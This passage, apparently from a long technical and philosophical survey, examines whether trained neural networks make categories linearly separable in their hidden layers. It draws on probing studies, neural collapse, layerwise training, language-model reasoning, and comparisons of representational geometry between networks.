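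37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a page on pattern recognition, goes further and advises against using more dimensions than training objects. It argues that there is no reason to expect a separating plane to classify new objects correctly in that case, because a plane can separate even randomly labelled objects when there are at least as many dimensions as objects. The reasoning is sound if all we know is that a separating plane exists, but the advice doesn't follow for real data. Zhang and colleagues' networks had far more weights than training images and still did well on new images when the training labels were correct.

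Cover acknowledges that his calculation leaves out two facts about real classifiers. Points of the same category may bunch together, and training methods tend to put the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between categories. A defender of separability can appeal to both. The margin of a hyperplane is its distance from the nearest training point. If the margin is μ, any new hidden point less than μ from a training point is on the same side as that point. Dirksen and colleagues note that a known margin gives a provable limit on the error rate for inputs from the same source as the training data. But a wide margin is a more demanding condition than separability, which requires only that the margin be positive.

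The margin has to be wide relative to the spread of the points, since doubling every activation doubles the margin without changing any answer. Even then, it may be a poor guide to test error. Zhang and colleagues exactly fitted the training labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the shortest weight vector that could do so. Its length was about 220, and the test error was 1.2%. After they processed the images with a wavelet transform, the length rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. For exact fits like these, a longer weight vector means a narrower margin, so choosing by margin alone would have meant choosing the worse classifier. However, the two fits used different spaces, and their margins may not be comparable.

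Held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs not used in training, is a more direct test. It readily identifies networks trained on random labels. If a hyperplane fitted to the training points also divides thousands of new points correctly, the division is very unlikely to be an accident of the training set. But held-out accuracy only measures the success we want to explain. To explain it, we have to show why the new points land on the correct side, for example because they fall inside a cluster or far from the boundary.

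### Comparison with an untrained network

Even good held-out accuracy does not show that training the hidden layers produced the useful separation of the categories. Zhang and colleagues passed the CIFAR10 images through a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. They chose its 32,000 filters at random and trained only a final classifier, using a kernel method, which amounts to a linear fit in a space of derived features. The test error was 17%, or 15% with regularisation, compared with 46% for a similar fit to the raw pixels.

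The small Inception network, with all its layers trained and no regularisation, had a test error of about 14%. Random filters gave most of the same improvement over raw pixels, presumably because applying the same filters across an image suits the way images are built. The trained network's error was about three percentage points lower than the random-filter network's, but the two differ in design and width, so this gap is not a clean measure of what training contributed. Adding cropped copies of the training images lowered the trained network's error to about 11%, but Zhang and colleagues did not report a result for random filters with these copies added.

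A fairer comparison would fit the same kind of readout to one network's hidden layer before and after training, then test both readouts on the same new inputs. Researchers who train linear probes can add a control task with arbitrary labels to measure how much the probe itself can learn. If the colours in a three-unit colour network were hard to separate before training but easy afterwards, and the same planes also separated new spectra by colour, the conventional view would have much better support than it gets from plots of the training points.

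## How class separation develops from layer to layer

Correct classification through a linear readout guarantees that categories are linearly separable only in the last hidden layer, and a deep network can have more than a hundred layers before it. Each layer may make the categories a little more separable, or training may produce a stronger structure, such as tight clusters. Training may also require separability only at the output, and categories may become separable in earlier layers only because this helps to meet that requirement.

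### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured separability at many layers of the same network. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on one layer's activations without changing the network. For a layer with activations h, the probe computes

p = softmax(W·h + b)

where softmax turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct class). This problem has no local minima for training to get stuck in, so a poor result usually reflects the layer and not an unlucky start. Alain and Bengio blocked the probes' error signals from reaching the network, which therefore learned what it would have learned without them.

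Under the definition used so far, two categories are either linearly separable or not. Alain and Bengio treat separability as a matter of degree and measure it by the probe's error on images outside its training set.

One of the probed networks was ResNet-50, which classifies ImageNet pictures. It consists largely of blocks that each take an input x, compute a correction r(x), and pass on x + r(x). Probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the sixteenth block.

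| Blocks | Channels | Probe error after the first of these blocks | Probe error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The probes' error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one percentage point. Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel, which holds one filter's responses across the whole image, to a single number. Later blocks had more channels, so their probes had more inputs, which makes separation easier. But this can't be the main reason for the improvement, because the error also fell within each group of blocks, where the number of channels was constant, and barely changed at two of the three points where the number of channels doubled.

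Alain and Bengio found a similarly steady improvement in Inception v3, using 1,000 randomly chosen activations per layer. Inception v3 is a less clean case than ResNet-50 because its training also uses a second classifier partway through the network, so some middle layers are trained directly for separability.

Class separation can improve with depth even without learning. In a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. In Inception v3, however, probes misclassified practically every ImageNet picture before training, so the separability seen after training was learned.

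### Separability as an indirect consequence

It may seem odd that later layers make the class easier to read, since they can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones. If Y depends on X, and Z depends only on Y, the data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information. But a linear classifier needs information in a form it can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone escape the lion.

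Alain and Bengio call the rise in separability "purely an indirect consequence" of the constraint on the last layer. It is indirect because the training objective measures error only at the output and doesn't directly reward separability in earlier layers. However, the objective doesn't explain why the improvement is so regular, which Alain and Bengio found surprising and thought deserved a deeper investigation.

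A network can also make progress that barely improves a linear probe's accuracy. Suppose it has to decide whether the number of 1s among four binary digits is odd. It first computes a, the XOR of the first two digits, and b, the XOR of the last two, and then computes the XOR of a and b. The first step completes two of the three XORs, but the best linear classifier gets only 12 of the 16 inputs right from a and b, compared with 11 from the original digits.

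Another of Alain and Bengio's experiments shows that training a network to separate classes at its output need not make them separable in every layer. They built a 128-layer network for MNIST, deliberately too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned to classify digits, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half. This fits the view that classes become separable in a layer only to the extent that the output depends on that layer.

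Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, prove that in a network with one hidden layer, training accuracy rises exactly when the hidden layer's degree of separability rises, provided each update gives the network the best possible readout for its new hidden layer. If that degree means the accuracy of the best linear readout, the theorem nearly restates its assumption. It also doesn't explain why layers further from the output should become more separable.

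### Compression within categories

Training can change distances in a hidden layer more than separability requires. People who learn to sort objects into categories often come to see members of the same category as more alike and members of different categories as more different, an effect called categorical perception. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, looked for this effect in networks with three hidden units.

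The inputs were 12 lines of different lengths. Harnad and his co-authors first trained each network to reproduce its input and measured the distances between the hidden points. They then trained it to keep reproducing the lines while also sorting them into short, medium and long, and measured the distances again. With all six ways of encoding the lines, distances had almost always shrunk within categories and grown between them.

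One cause was that the hidden points moved towards linear separability. After the first stage of training, planes often could not separate the three categories, so some points had to move. Training continues to push the points even after planes can separate the categories. Harnad and colleagues found that each point is pushed away from the planes between categories, and that the push weakens rapidly with distance.

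Ordinary training can compress a category that is already separable, because the error signal for a sigmoid output unit never quite reaches 0. For a point whose correct output is 1, the signal is about 0.053 when z = 1 and 0.002 when z = 3. The signal is about 25 times as strong for the point nearer the boundary, so that point moves faster than the other and the distance between them shrinks.

This compression did not guarantee correct answers on new inputs, because the result also depended on how the inputs were encoded. In a further test, Harnad and colleagues trained networks to sort only the shortest and longest lines in each category. One network received each line as a single active unit among twelve, a code in which lines 4 and 5 are no more alike than lines 4 and 12. It misclassified the lines it had not been trained to sort. Another network received a blurred version of a code that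 switches on more units for longer lines, and it classified those lines correctly.

These networks have only one hidden layer, directly before the output, where separability is needed most. They therefore cannot show whether compression also occurs many layers earlier.

### Average distances between and within classes

To follow compression through a deep network, a researcher needs a measure that can distinguish tight classes from merely separable ones. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, propose the generalised discrimination value, or GDV. They rescale each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by twice its standard deviation. For a layer with D units and C classes, the GDV is then

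GDV = (1/√D) × [ (1/C) × Σ_c d(c) − 2/(C(C − 1)) × Σ_{c<m} d(c, m) ]

Here d(c) is the average distance between two points of class c, and d(c, m) is the average distance between a point of class c and a point of class m. The value is about 0 when the labels are random and reaches −1 when the classes are compact and far apart.

The GDV, which Schilling and colleagues call a measure of class separability, does not measure linear separability. The two rows of ten points from the discussion of clusters are linearly separable, and their GDV is about −0.40. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, a line still separates the rows, but the GDV changes to about +0.05. Rescaling the coordinates stretched the gap between the rows before the rotation, but it cannot do so afterwards because each coordinate then mixes the gap with the length of the rows.

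Schilling and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 15 layers on three sets of images. The GDV began to fall immediately with MNIST digits, after two layers with fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and after five with CIFAR10. It sometimes rose in the early layers. They suggest that difficult images first need preparatory steps that temporarily merge the classes. The parity example shows how such a step could be useful, although they did not identify the steps in their networks.

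They also trained networks of 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR10. The GDV at any given layer was about the same whatever the total depth. The classes therefore did not separate faster in the shallower networks, as would be expected if the hidden layers divided the separation evenly among themselves. The three-layer network also ended before the layer at which the GDV starts to fall in deeper networks. Yet a comparable network in the random-label experiments, with three hidden layers of 512 units, classified 52% of new CIFAR10 images correctly after training on true labels. A linear readout can evidently extract a good deal of information about the class before the classes are much separated in average distance.

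Schilling and colleagues prefer the GDV to accuracy because, they argue, training a classifier attached to a hidden layer changes that layer. This objection doesn't apply to Alain and Bengio's probes, which were trained without sending error signals back into the network.

The GDV can fall even when training uses no class labels. Schilling and colleagues trained a deep belief network, which learns to model its inputs one layer at a time, on unlabelled MNIST digits. The GDV fell over about the first 30 layers and then slowly rose. This finding may not apply to harder images, because images of the same handwritten digit already resemble one another in the input.

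### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme form of compression. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020, after training classifiers well beyond the point where they made no errors on the training set. Let μ_c be the average last-layer activation for class c, and let m_c be μ_c minus the average of all the class averages. With equally large classes, four things tend to happen as training continues:

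- The points of each class shrink towards their average, μ_c.
- The vectors m_c become equally long, and the angle between any two of them becomes the same.
- The readout's weights for class c come to point in the same direction as m_c.
- The readout gives each point the class whose average is nearest.

The second property fixes the angle. The vectors m_c add up to zero by definition. If each has length 1 and the angle between any two is θ, the squared length of their sum is

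C + C(C − 1) × cos θ = 0

so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between the vectors. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

Full collapse implies one-versus-rest separability. Along m_c, with the overall average at 0, class c lies at 1 and every other class lies at −1/(C − 1), so a hyperplane through the overall average separates class c from the rest. One-versus-rest separability does not imply full collapse, as the example of the two rows of points shows.

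Papyan, Han and Donoho's four properties concern the last hidden layer. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su looked for a similar process in earlier layers and proposed a "law of data separation". According to *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023), they found that a measure of how poorly the classes are separated shrinks at a geometric rate with depth:

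D_k ≈ ρ^k × D_0

where k is the layer and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.7, for example, each layer removes 30% of what remains, and about 3% is left after ten layers. Their measure is D = trace(S_W × S_B⁺), where S_W describes the spread within classes, S_B describes the spread of the class averages, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse.

The apparent conflict between this law and the delay that Schilling and colleagues observed may arise because the two studies measure separation differently. He and Su's measure, D, ignores spread in directions where the class averages do not differ. The two rows score 0 on it, the best possible score, both before and after rotation. A layer could therefore reduce D while the overall distances, and so the GDV, hardly change. Calculating both measures for the same networks would test whether this explains the conflict.

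He and Su gave no theoretical explanation for the pattern. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* offers one for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Spread within classes also shrinks at a geometric rate in these networks. Because their layers cannot make inseparable classes separable, this result shows that layers can compress classes step by step without creating any separability. According to the paper, linear networks may not give a complete picture of nonlinear ones.

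### Late clusters in ResNet152

Doimo (2025) directly compared separability and clustering in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. The comparison used 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes and two trained networks, ResNet152 (a deeper version of ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them at each stage.

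At various layers, Doimo trained linear probes and also searched for clusters without using the labels. Doimo looked for peaks, where points are denser than in the surrounding region, and counted two peaks as distinct only if the dip between them was too deep to be a chance fluctuation. Doimo then compared the clusters with the true classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of images both groupings put together or both put apart. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

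In ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost in a straight line with depth. Clusters matching the classes appeared only near the output:

| Layer | Share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours in its own class | Agreement between clusters and classes |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 | 0.6 |

For more than a hundred layers, then, a linear classifier could identify the classes increasingly well even though the points did not yet form class clusters. This makes it hard to explain all of a network's processing by clusters. Shea's account may still fit the last few layers, where an image is likely to lie among others of its class.

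In the vision transformer, clusters matching the classes began to emerge around block 13, and probe accuracy levelled off around block 18. The late emergence of clusters in ResNet152 therefore does not generalize to all deep networks.

The search may also have missed some clusters. With only 300 images per class, the dip between two real clusters may be too shallow to distinguish from chance, especially if the points vary in many directions. Doimo notes that the search finds more peaks when the points vary in fewer directions, and gives this as one reason the two networks differ.

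Clusters also formed late in training. Doimo trained a ResNet152 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. At the output, the share of neighbours in the same class grew mostly in the first 13 epochs, but the agreement between clusters and classes rose steadily to the end. Training accuracy reached 57% by epoch 10 and gained only about 20 points after that. The network evidently didn't need well-formed clusters to reach most of its accuracy, although they may have helped with the rest.

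### Training each layer to separate the classes

Measurements of ordinary networks cannot show whether separability in the middle layers is useful, because everything in the network changes together. Two groups of researchers made separability part of the training objective instead.

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained convolutional networks one layer at a time. They trained each new layer together with a temporary classifier, then froze the layer and added the next one. If the classifier is linear, this method trains each layer to make the classes as linearly separable as possible. A classifier with hidden layers of its own instead trains each layer to produce output that a small network can classify well.

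| Temporary classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.3% | 58.1% |
| One hidden layer | 90.4% | 65.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 91.7% | 69.7% |

The first row shows that maximising separability layer by layer can produce a good classifier. The classifier's ImageNet accuracy is slightly higher than the 56.5% of AlexNet, which was trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR10, the same design reached 89.7% with ordinary training, only 1.4 points higher than with layer-by-layer training.

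The improvement in the lower rows is harder to interpret. The last temporary classifier stays in the finished network, so networks trained with deeper temporary classifiers end up with more layers. Their layer widths also differ from those of the linear version. These differences, rather than better intermediate layers, could explain the extra accuracy.

Belilovsky and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a further experiment on CIFAR10. They froze the trained layers and fitted new classifiers at every depth, some linear and some with one or two hidden layers. In networks trained for linear separability, the early layers were more linearly separable, but the gains then levelled off. Networks trained with deeper temporary classifiers improved more slowly in the early layers but ended up more linearly separable, although their training objective did not directly target this. Their layers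 also provided much better inputs for small convolutional networks.

Belilovsky and colleagues conclude that linear separability is "not the sole criterion" of a good layer. The experiment supports the stronger claim that making each layer as separable as possible is not necessarily the best way to make the last one separable. It may be better for a layer to keep information that only a later layer can use, such as a and b in the parity example.

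Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2023), in *Hidden Classification Layers*, trained all the layers together but gave most hidden layers a linear classifier of their own. The network minimised

total loss = output loss + Σ_j λ_j × (loss of the classifier on layer j)

where each λ_j sets how much separability in that layer counts. Setting them all to 0 gives ordinary training. Apicella and his co-authors compared the two methods in 13 combinations of network and image set, and the added classifiers improved test accuracy in every one.

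| Network and images | Ordinary training | With hidden classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, CIFAR10 | 66.2% | 71.5% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 with altered copies | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR100 | 60.1% | 63.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR100 with altered copies | 74.7% | 75.4% |

(The altered copies were shifted or mirrored versions of the training images, and CIFAR100 is a similar set with 100 classes.)

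Chance is unlikely to explain why all thirteen results improved, but it may explain the smallest gains, since Apicella and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs. The gains for ResNet18 shrank sharply when the training set included altered copies of its images. This suggests that the hidden classifiers have partly the same effect as the copies, which reduce the network's tendency to fit accidental features of its training images.

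Even the large gains may not come from greater separability, because the added classifiers also give early layers a more direct error signal, which could make training easier regardless of the geometry. The GDV improved in most cases with the added classifiers. But with or without them, it changed little in the first layers and fell sharply only in the last ones, so directly rewarding separability in early layers did not produce compact classes there.

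### Separability during language-model reasoning

An image classifier must always output the same kind of category, so it is hard to tell whether its hidden layers make categories separable in general or only those needed for the output. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the categories it needs change along the way. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used manifold capacity to track this process.

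Suppose the activations x_i belong to two categories, with labels y_i of +1 and −1. The capacity is

α = 2/N*, where N* = average of |Π(t)|²

Here t is a random vector with independent, normally distributed coordinates. Π(t) is the point nearest to t in the cone of all sums of the vectors y_i·x_i with non-negative weights. N* is roughly the number of dimensions a random projection must keep for the two categories to remain separable. A high capacity means few dimensions are enough.

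Two linearly separable layers can have very different capacities. If a layer has 256 activations of equal length, all at right angles to one another, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of them, but N* is 128 and the capacity is only about 0.016. If the same 256 activations instead collapse to two points at right angles, one for each category, N* is 1 and the capacity is 2.

Chun and colleagues gave the language model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". The model wrote out the result of each step before giving the final answer. It answered 99% of 31-step expressions correctly, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately. At each stage, Chun and colleagues grouped the activations from different expressions by the correct result of one step and calculated the capacity.

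The capacity for a step's result rose just before the model wrote that result, then fell almost to baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when a later step needed the result. Linear probe accuracy, by contrast, was above 90% while the model worked through the next two steps. Chun and colleagues conclude that probes detect information the model has retained, while capacity shows when that information is ready for use.

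The rise in separability also began in the middle layers and spread to the others as the model approached the result, so separability did not simply grow with depth. After the model moved past the result, the middle layers quickly lost the capacity, while the early layers kept some of it. The steady rise in ResNet-50 may therefore reflect its single, unchanging task.

Capacity still rose the second time when Chun and colleagues told the model to replace the earlier results with asterisks, so the rise did not depend on the model preparing to write those results again. A hidden layer can thus make categories separable for use in a later computation as well as for choosing the next word in the output.

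The timing fits their interpretation, but they did not alter the activations to test whether lower capacity causes mistakes. They found the same pattern in other models and in a task that involved deciding whether applicants meet written criteria. Those models were small or medium-sized, and every task had a fixed series of steps, so larger models and open-ended problems may behave differently.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

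Alain and Bengio suggest training a network to discourage certain hidden layers from being useful to linear classifiers. This would test whether separability in those layers matters. If accuracy stayed the same while the layers became much less separable, their usual separability would be a by-product. If accuracy fell, the result would be ambiguous, because any additional constraint might make training harder. A control network could receive an equally strong penalty for making an irrelevant property, such as the tint of the image, linearly readable. A larger drop in accuracy in the first network than in the control would be evidence that class separability matters.

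The experiment would have to exempt the last hidden layer, since a linear readout cannot work without separability there. It should also use small nonlinear classifiers to check whether the penalised layers still contain the class in another form. A network might replace a binary class c with two numbers, r and the XOR of c and r, where r is an unrelated feature of the image. A linear probe would do poorly on these, but the next layer could recover c with two ReLU units. If networks readily adopted such codes without losing accuracy, their middle layers would only need to keep the class recoverable, not linearly separable.

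A similar penalty could test how much compression matters by keeping each class's points spread out while leaving the classes separable. For the layer-by-layer method, a fairer comparison would use networks of the same size, discard all the temporary classifiers, and fit the same kind of final classifier to each network. If layers trained with nonlinear temporary classifiers still gave better results, the extra depth of the finished networks could not explain the difference.

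## Whether the same separable categories imply the same internal structure

Two layers can separate the same categories without error but arrange the points within and between those categories differently. On Churchland's view and O'Brien and Opie's, these differences affect what a layer represents, but on Shea's and Azhar's they do not. It therefore matters how much the arrangement can vary while the categories stay separable, and how much it does vary in trained networks.

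### Ten arrangements of dark and light items

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, illustrate the possibilities with drawings of ten imaginary brain regions. Each dot is the region's response to one item, and most of the drawings contain a category of dark items and a category of light ones. A halo around each dot marks the margin of error, so items with overlapping halos are indistinguishable. In five of the drawings, the categories are linearly separable:

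- The dark and light items lie on parallel lines, with each dark item opposite a light partner.
- All the items form a single cluster, and a line through it divides the categories.
- Each category forms its own cluster, and every item is distinct.
- Each category forms its own cluster, but the dark items are indistinguishable from one another.
- Each category forms its own cluster, and the items within each are indistinguishable.

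A linear classifier could identify the category correctly in all five drawings, but the drawings differ in what else it could identify. In the last drawing, it could identify only the category. In the drawing with parallel lines, it could also identify which pair an item belongs to. For example, if the dark items were photographs of ten people frowning and the light items were photographs of the same people smiling, an item's position along the lines would identify the person.

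Brain regions can differ in a similar way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a study in which Brouwer and Heeger used brain scans to compare how two visual areas, V1 and V4, respond to colours. Responses to the same colour clustered tightly in V1, which suggests that a classifier could identify the colour from them. But only V4's arrangement of the colours matched the way people perceive them. A test of whether colours can be decoded might not reveal this difference.

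### Colour networks trained on three tasks

Townsend's thesis examines how much trained networks differ in practice. It covers 660 networks, each with one hidden layer, that classify the reflectance spectra of Munsell colour chips. The Munsell system describes a colour by its hue, lightness and saturation, so the same spectra can be used for three tasks. Townsend used Laakso and Cottrell's 627 spectra, which cover five hues, and a set of 1,269 spectra that adds five intermediate hues. The three tasks and two sets of spectra gave six groups of 105 or 120 networks each. The hidden layers had between two and 25 units, and each group had five networks of each size.

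On average, the hue and lightness networks classified about 97% or more of the test spectra correctly. The saturation networks were less accurate, at 81% for the smaller set and 87% for the larger one.

Townsend compared every pair of networks in a group by correlating the distances between their hidden points, as Laakso and Cottrell had done, but did this three times. The first comparison used all the hidden points, the second used only the average point of each category, and the third used only distances between points of the same category.

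| Task | Number of spectra | All points | Category averages | Within categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hues | 627 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 8 lightness levels | 627 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 7 saturation levels | 627 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 10 hues | 1,269 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 8 lightness levels | 1,269 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 7 saturation levels | 1,269 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Correlations were much lower between networks trained on different tasks with the same spectra. Over all points, they ranged from 0.07, between hue and lightness in the larger set, to 0.57, between hue and saturation in the smaller one. This is good evidence that the task shapes the hidden layer. If the networks had only passed on the arrangement of their inputs, the correlations between tasks would have been as high as those within a task.

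Comparing category averages also addresses a weakness of Laakso and Cottrell's original test, in which a high correlation could come mostly from the division into colours. The distances between categories closely matched across Townsend's networks even when only those distances were compared.

Some of this agreement comes from the inputs. In the five-hue networks, the distances between category averages in the hidden layer correlated at 0.76 with the same distances in the input. If two networks each had that correlation with the input and otherwise had nothing in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58, but it was actually 0.92. Within hues, the same calculation gives 0.29, but the actual correlation was 0.66. The networks therefore have more in common than their resemblance to the input explains. Training may not have produced all of the rest, since untrained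 networks of the same design might distort the inputs in similar ways.

Townsend also compared the category averages with the Munsell system, which spaces hues equally around a circle and places levels of lightness and saturation along a line. The correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. The comparison is easy for five hues because five equally spaced points on a circle have only two different distances between them, so it only tests whether neighbouring hues are closer together than the others. Ten hues have five different distances, so their correlation of 0.97 is more impressive.

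These results show that the networks consistently develop relations between categories that nobody trained them to encode. According to Townsend, this supports structural resemblance and contradicts Shea's claim that relations between clusters don't matter. But Shea's claim is about what gives a cluster its content, and he can accept that the clusters have a consistent arrangement. Townsend grants that the colour networks don't explicitly use these relations and calls them unexploited content, a term from the philosopher Robert Cummins. Shea could reply that a relation the network doesn't use is not yet content.

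The experiments also used only networks with a single hidden layer of at most 25 units, trained on colours, which have an unusually simple order. The results cannot show whether the internal structures of deep networks trained on thousands of kinds of object would match as closely.

### Face networks that agree on less

The agreement was not guaranteed, even in small networks. Townsend also trained networks to identify people from photographs, with one output unit per person. The CAFE images showed ten people, and the Yale images showed fifteen. The networks correctly identified the person in 91% to 99% of the test images.

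| Distances compared | 80 hidden units, CAFE | 80 hidden units, Yale | 5 to 25 hidden units, CAFE | 5 to 25 hidden units, Yale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Category averages | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Within categories | 0.66 | 0.87 | under 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks separated the people, but the correlations show almost no agreement between them about which people are closest together. The networks' high correlations over all points must come mainly from the separation itself. Townsend suggests these networks may have been too small to encode relations that the task didn't require. But size alone cannot be the reason, since colour networks with as few as two hidden units belonged to groups that agreed closely.

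A correlation near 0 can also exaggerate the disagreement. Townsend tried another measure, which Churchland had proposed:

similarity = 1 − average of |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are corresponding distances in two networks, after rescaling one network to match the other's overall size. On this measure, the category averages of the small face networks had similarities of 0.94 for CAFE and 0.93 for Yale.

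Suppose the distances between three people are 10, 11 and 12 in one network and 12, 11 and 10 in another. The correlation is −1, but Churchland's measure gives 0.94, because no distance differs much between the networks. The small face networks may therefore all place people at roughly equal distances from one another, and differ only in the small departures from equality. The correlation is more useful for finding out which people a network treats as most alike, and Churchland's measure for comparing overall shape.

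The incoming weights of the colour networks also varied. O'Brien and Opie had studied networks with three colours and three hidden units, and found that each hidden unit's weights resembled the average spectrum of one colour. Townsend looked for the same match in networks trained on five hues, but found it in only some of the units in two networks with five hidden units. Examples with two, three, four and 25 hidden units showed no clear match. These were visual comparisons of a few networks, but they suggest that the match depended on having one hidden unit per colour.

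### One function with many geometries

Townsend's networks show which arrangements training tends to produce. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, instead work out which arrangements are possible for a network that computes a given function. They start with a linear network that has one hidden layer:

y = W2·W1·x

W1 contains the weights into the hidden layer, and W2 is the readout. Let Q be any invertible matrix. If we replace W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same for every input, but each hidden point h moves to Q·h.

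This kind of change turns flat boundaries into flat boundaries, so it leaves the same groups linearly separable. It can still change which points are neighbours. Networks A and C from the earlier colour example, which disagree about whether red is closer to purple or to green, show this. With a shift that the biases can provide, the following change moves A's three points exactly onto C's:

h1′ = 0.5 − h1

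h2′ = 0.067 + 1.33·h1 − h2

If A's hidden layer is linear, a corresponding change to its readout would keep every output the same. The two hidden layers can therefore support the same function even though the correlation between their distances is −1.

Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the weights that minimize a linear network's training error. The formula allows almost any arrangement of the hidden points. For a task that involved linking items to positions in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the hidden points in the shape of an elephant, and the network still performed the task as well as possible.

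Resistance to noise in the weights favours a more orderly arrangement of the hidden layer, because it depends on W1 and W2 separately. Accuracy on new inputs and resistance to noise in the inputs depend only on the product W2·W1. Many different hidden layers give the same product, so neither favours a more orderly arrangement.

Two networks that give the same output can differ in how much noise in their weights affects them. In a network with one hidden unit, an input weight of 1 and a readout weight of 1 turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. An input weight of 10 and a readout weight of 0.1 give the same output. If independent noise with variance σ² disturbs each weight, the average squared error is about 2σ² in the first case and 100σ² in the second, because the noise in the readout weight is multiplied by the hidden activation, which is ten times larger in the second case.

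For larger linear networks, Braun and colleagues show that the weights most resistant to such noise are those that minimise the combined size of the hidden activations and the readout weights. In these solutions, the training data completely determine the distances between hidden points, but not the choice of axes. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific.

This may explain why Townsend's colour networks have similar arrangements. The task alone did not require similar arrangements, but training may favour solutions with small weights, which are also more alike. Braun and colleagues consider their results compatible with this idea, although their analysis doesn't cover how a network reaches a solution. Adding noise to the weights of trained colour networks could test the explanation. If it is right, the networks whose arrangements differ most from the rest should lose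 accuracy fastest.

Multiplying by Q does not usually work in a nonlinear network, because the activation function acts on each unit separately. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified MNIST digits. They adjusted its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted class of every training image to stay the same. The result shows that hidden activations can vary greatly without changing the predicted classes of the training images. It is weaker than the linear result, because the exact outputs and the predicted classes of other images could change.

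Other changes kept the outputs exactly the same for all inputs. One change added hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0. These units could reasonably be excluded because they play no part in the network's function, but an investigator would then have to know which activity affects the output before drawing conclusions from the distances. The added units also made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as the linear theory would suggest, because noise makes their outgoing weights nonzero.

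### Similar geometries from different features

Conversely, two networks can have nearly the same geometry while relying on different features of their inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed this with VGG-16, a convolutional network. They trained one copy on ordinary CIFAR10 images and other copies on the same images with one added pixel whose location indicated the class.

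In one version, they chose the ten pixel locations so that the distances between them followed the distances between classes in the ordinary network. The copy trained on these images classified them perfectly but did no better than chance when the pixel was missing. The ordinary network ignored the pixel. Yet on images with the pixel, the two networks' geometries were about as similar as those of two ordinary networks. They were much less similar on images without the pixel, and also when the pixel locations did not follow the ordinary network's distances.

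Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the recordings as well as a network that had learned from the images themselves.

In these experiments the researchers placed the pixels and patches to produce a match, so the results do not show how often matches occur by accident. Dujmović and colleagues argue that accidental matches are plausible in ordinary images because categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a network that relied on shape and one that relied on texture could arrange these categories similarly. Telling the two networks apart requires images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another.

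How similar two networks appear also depends on the measure used. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that comparisons of this kind do not settle whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain, partly because researchers use different similarity measures. Two measures can give very different results for the same networks, as with the small face networks, which had a correlation of 0.07 but a similarity of 0.94 on Churchland's measure.

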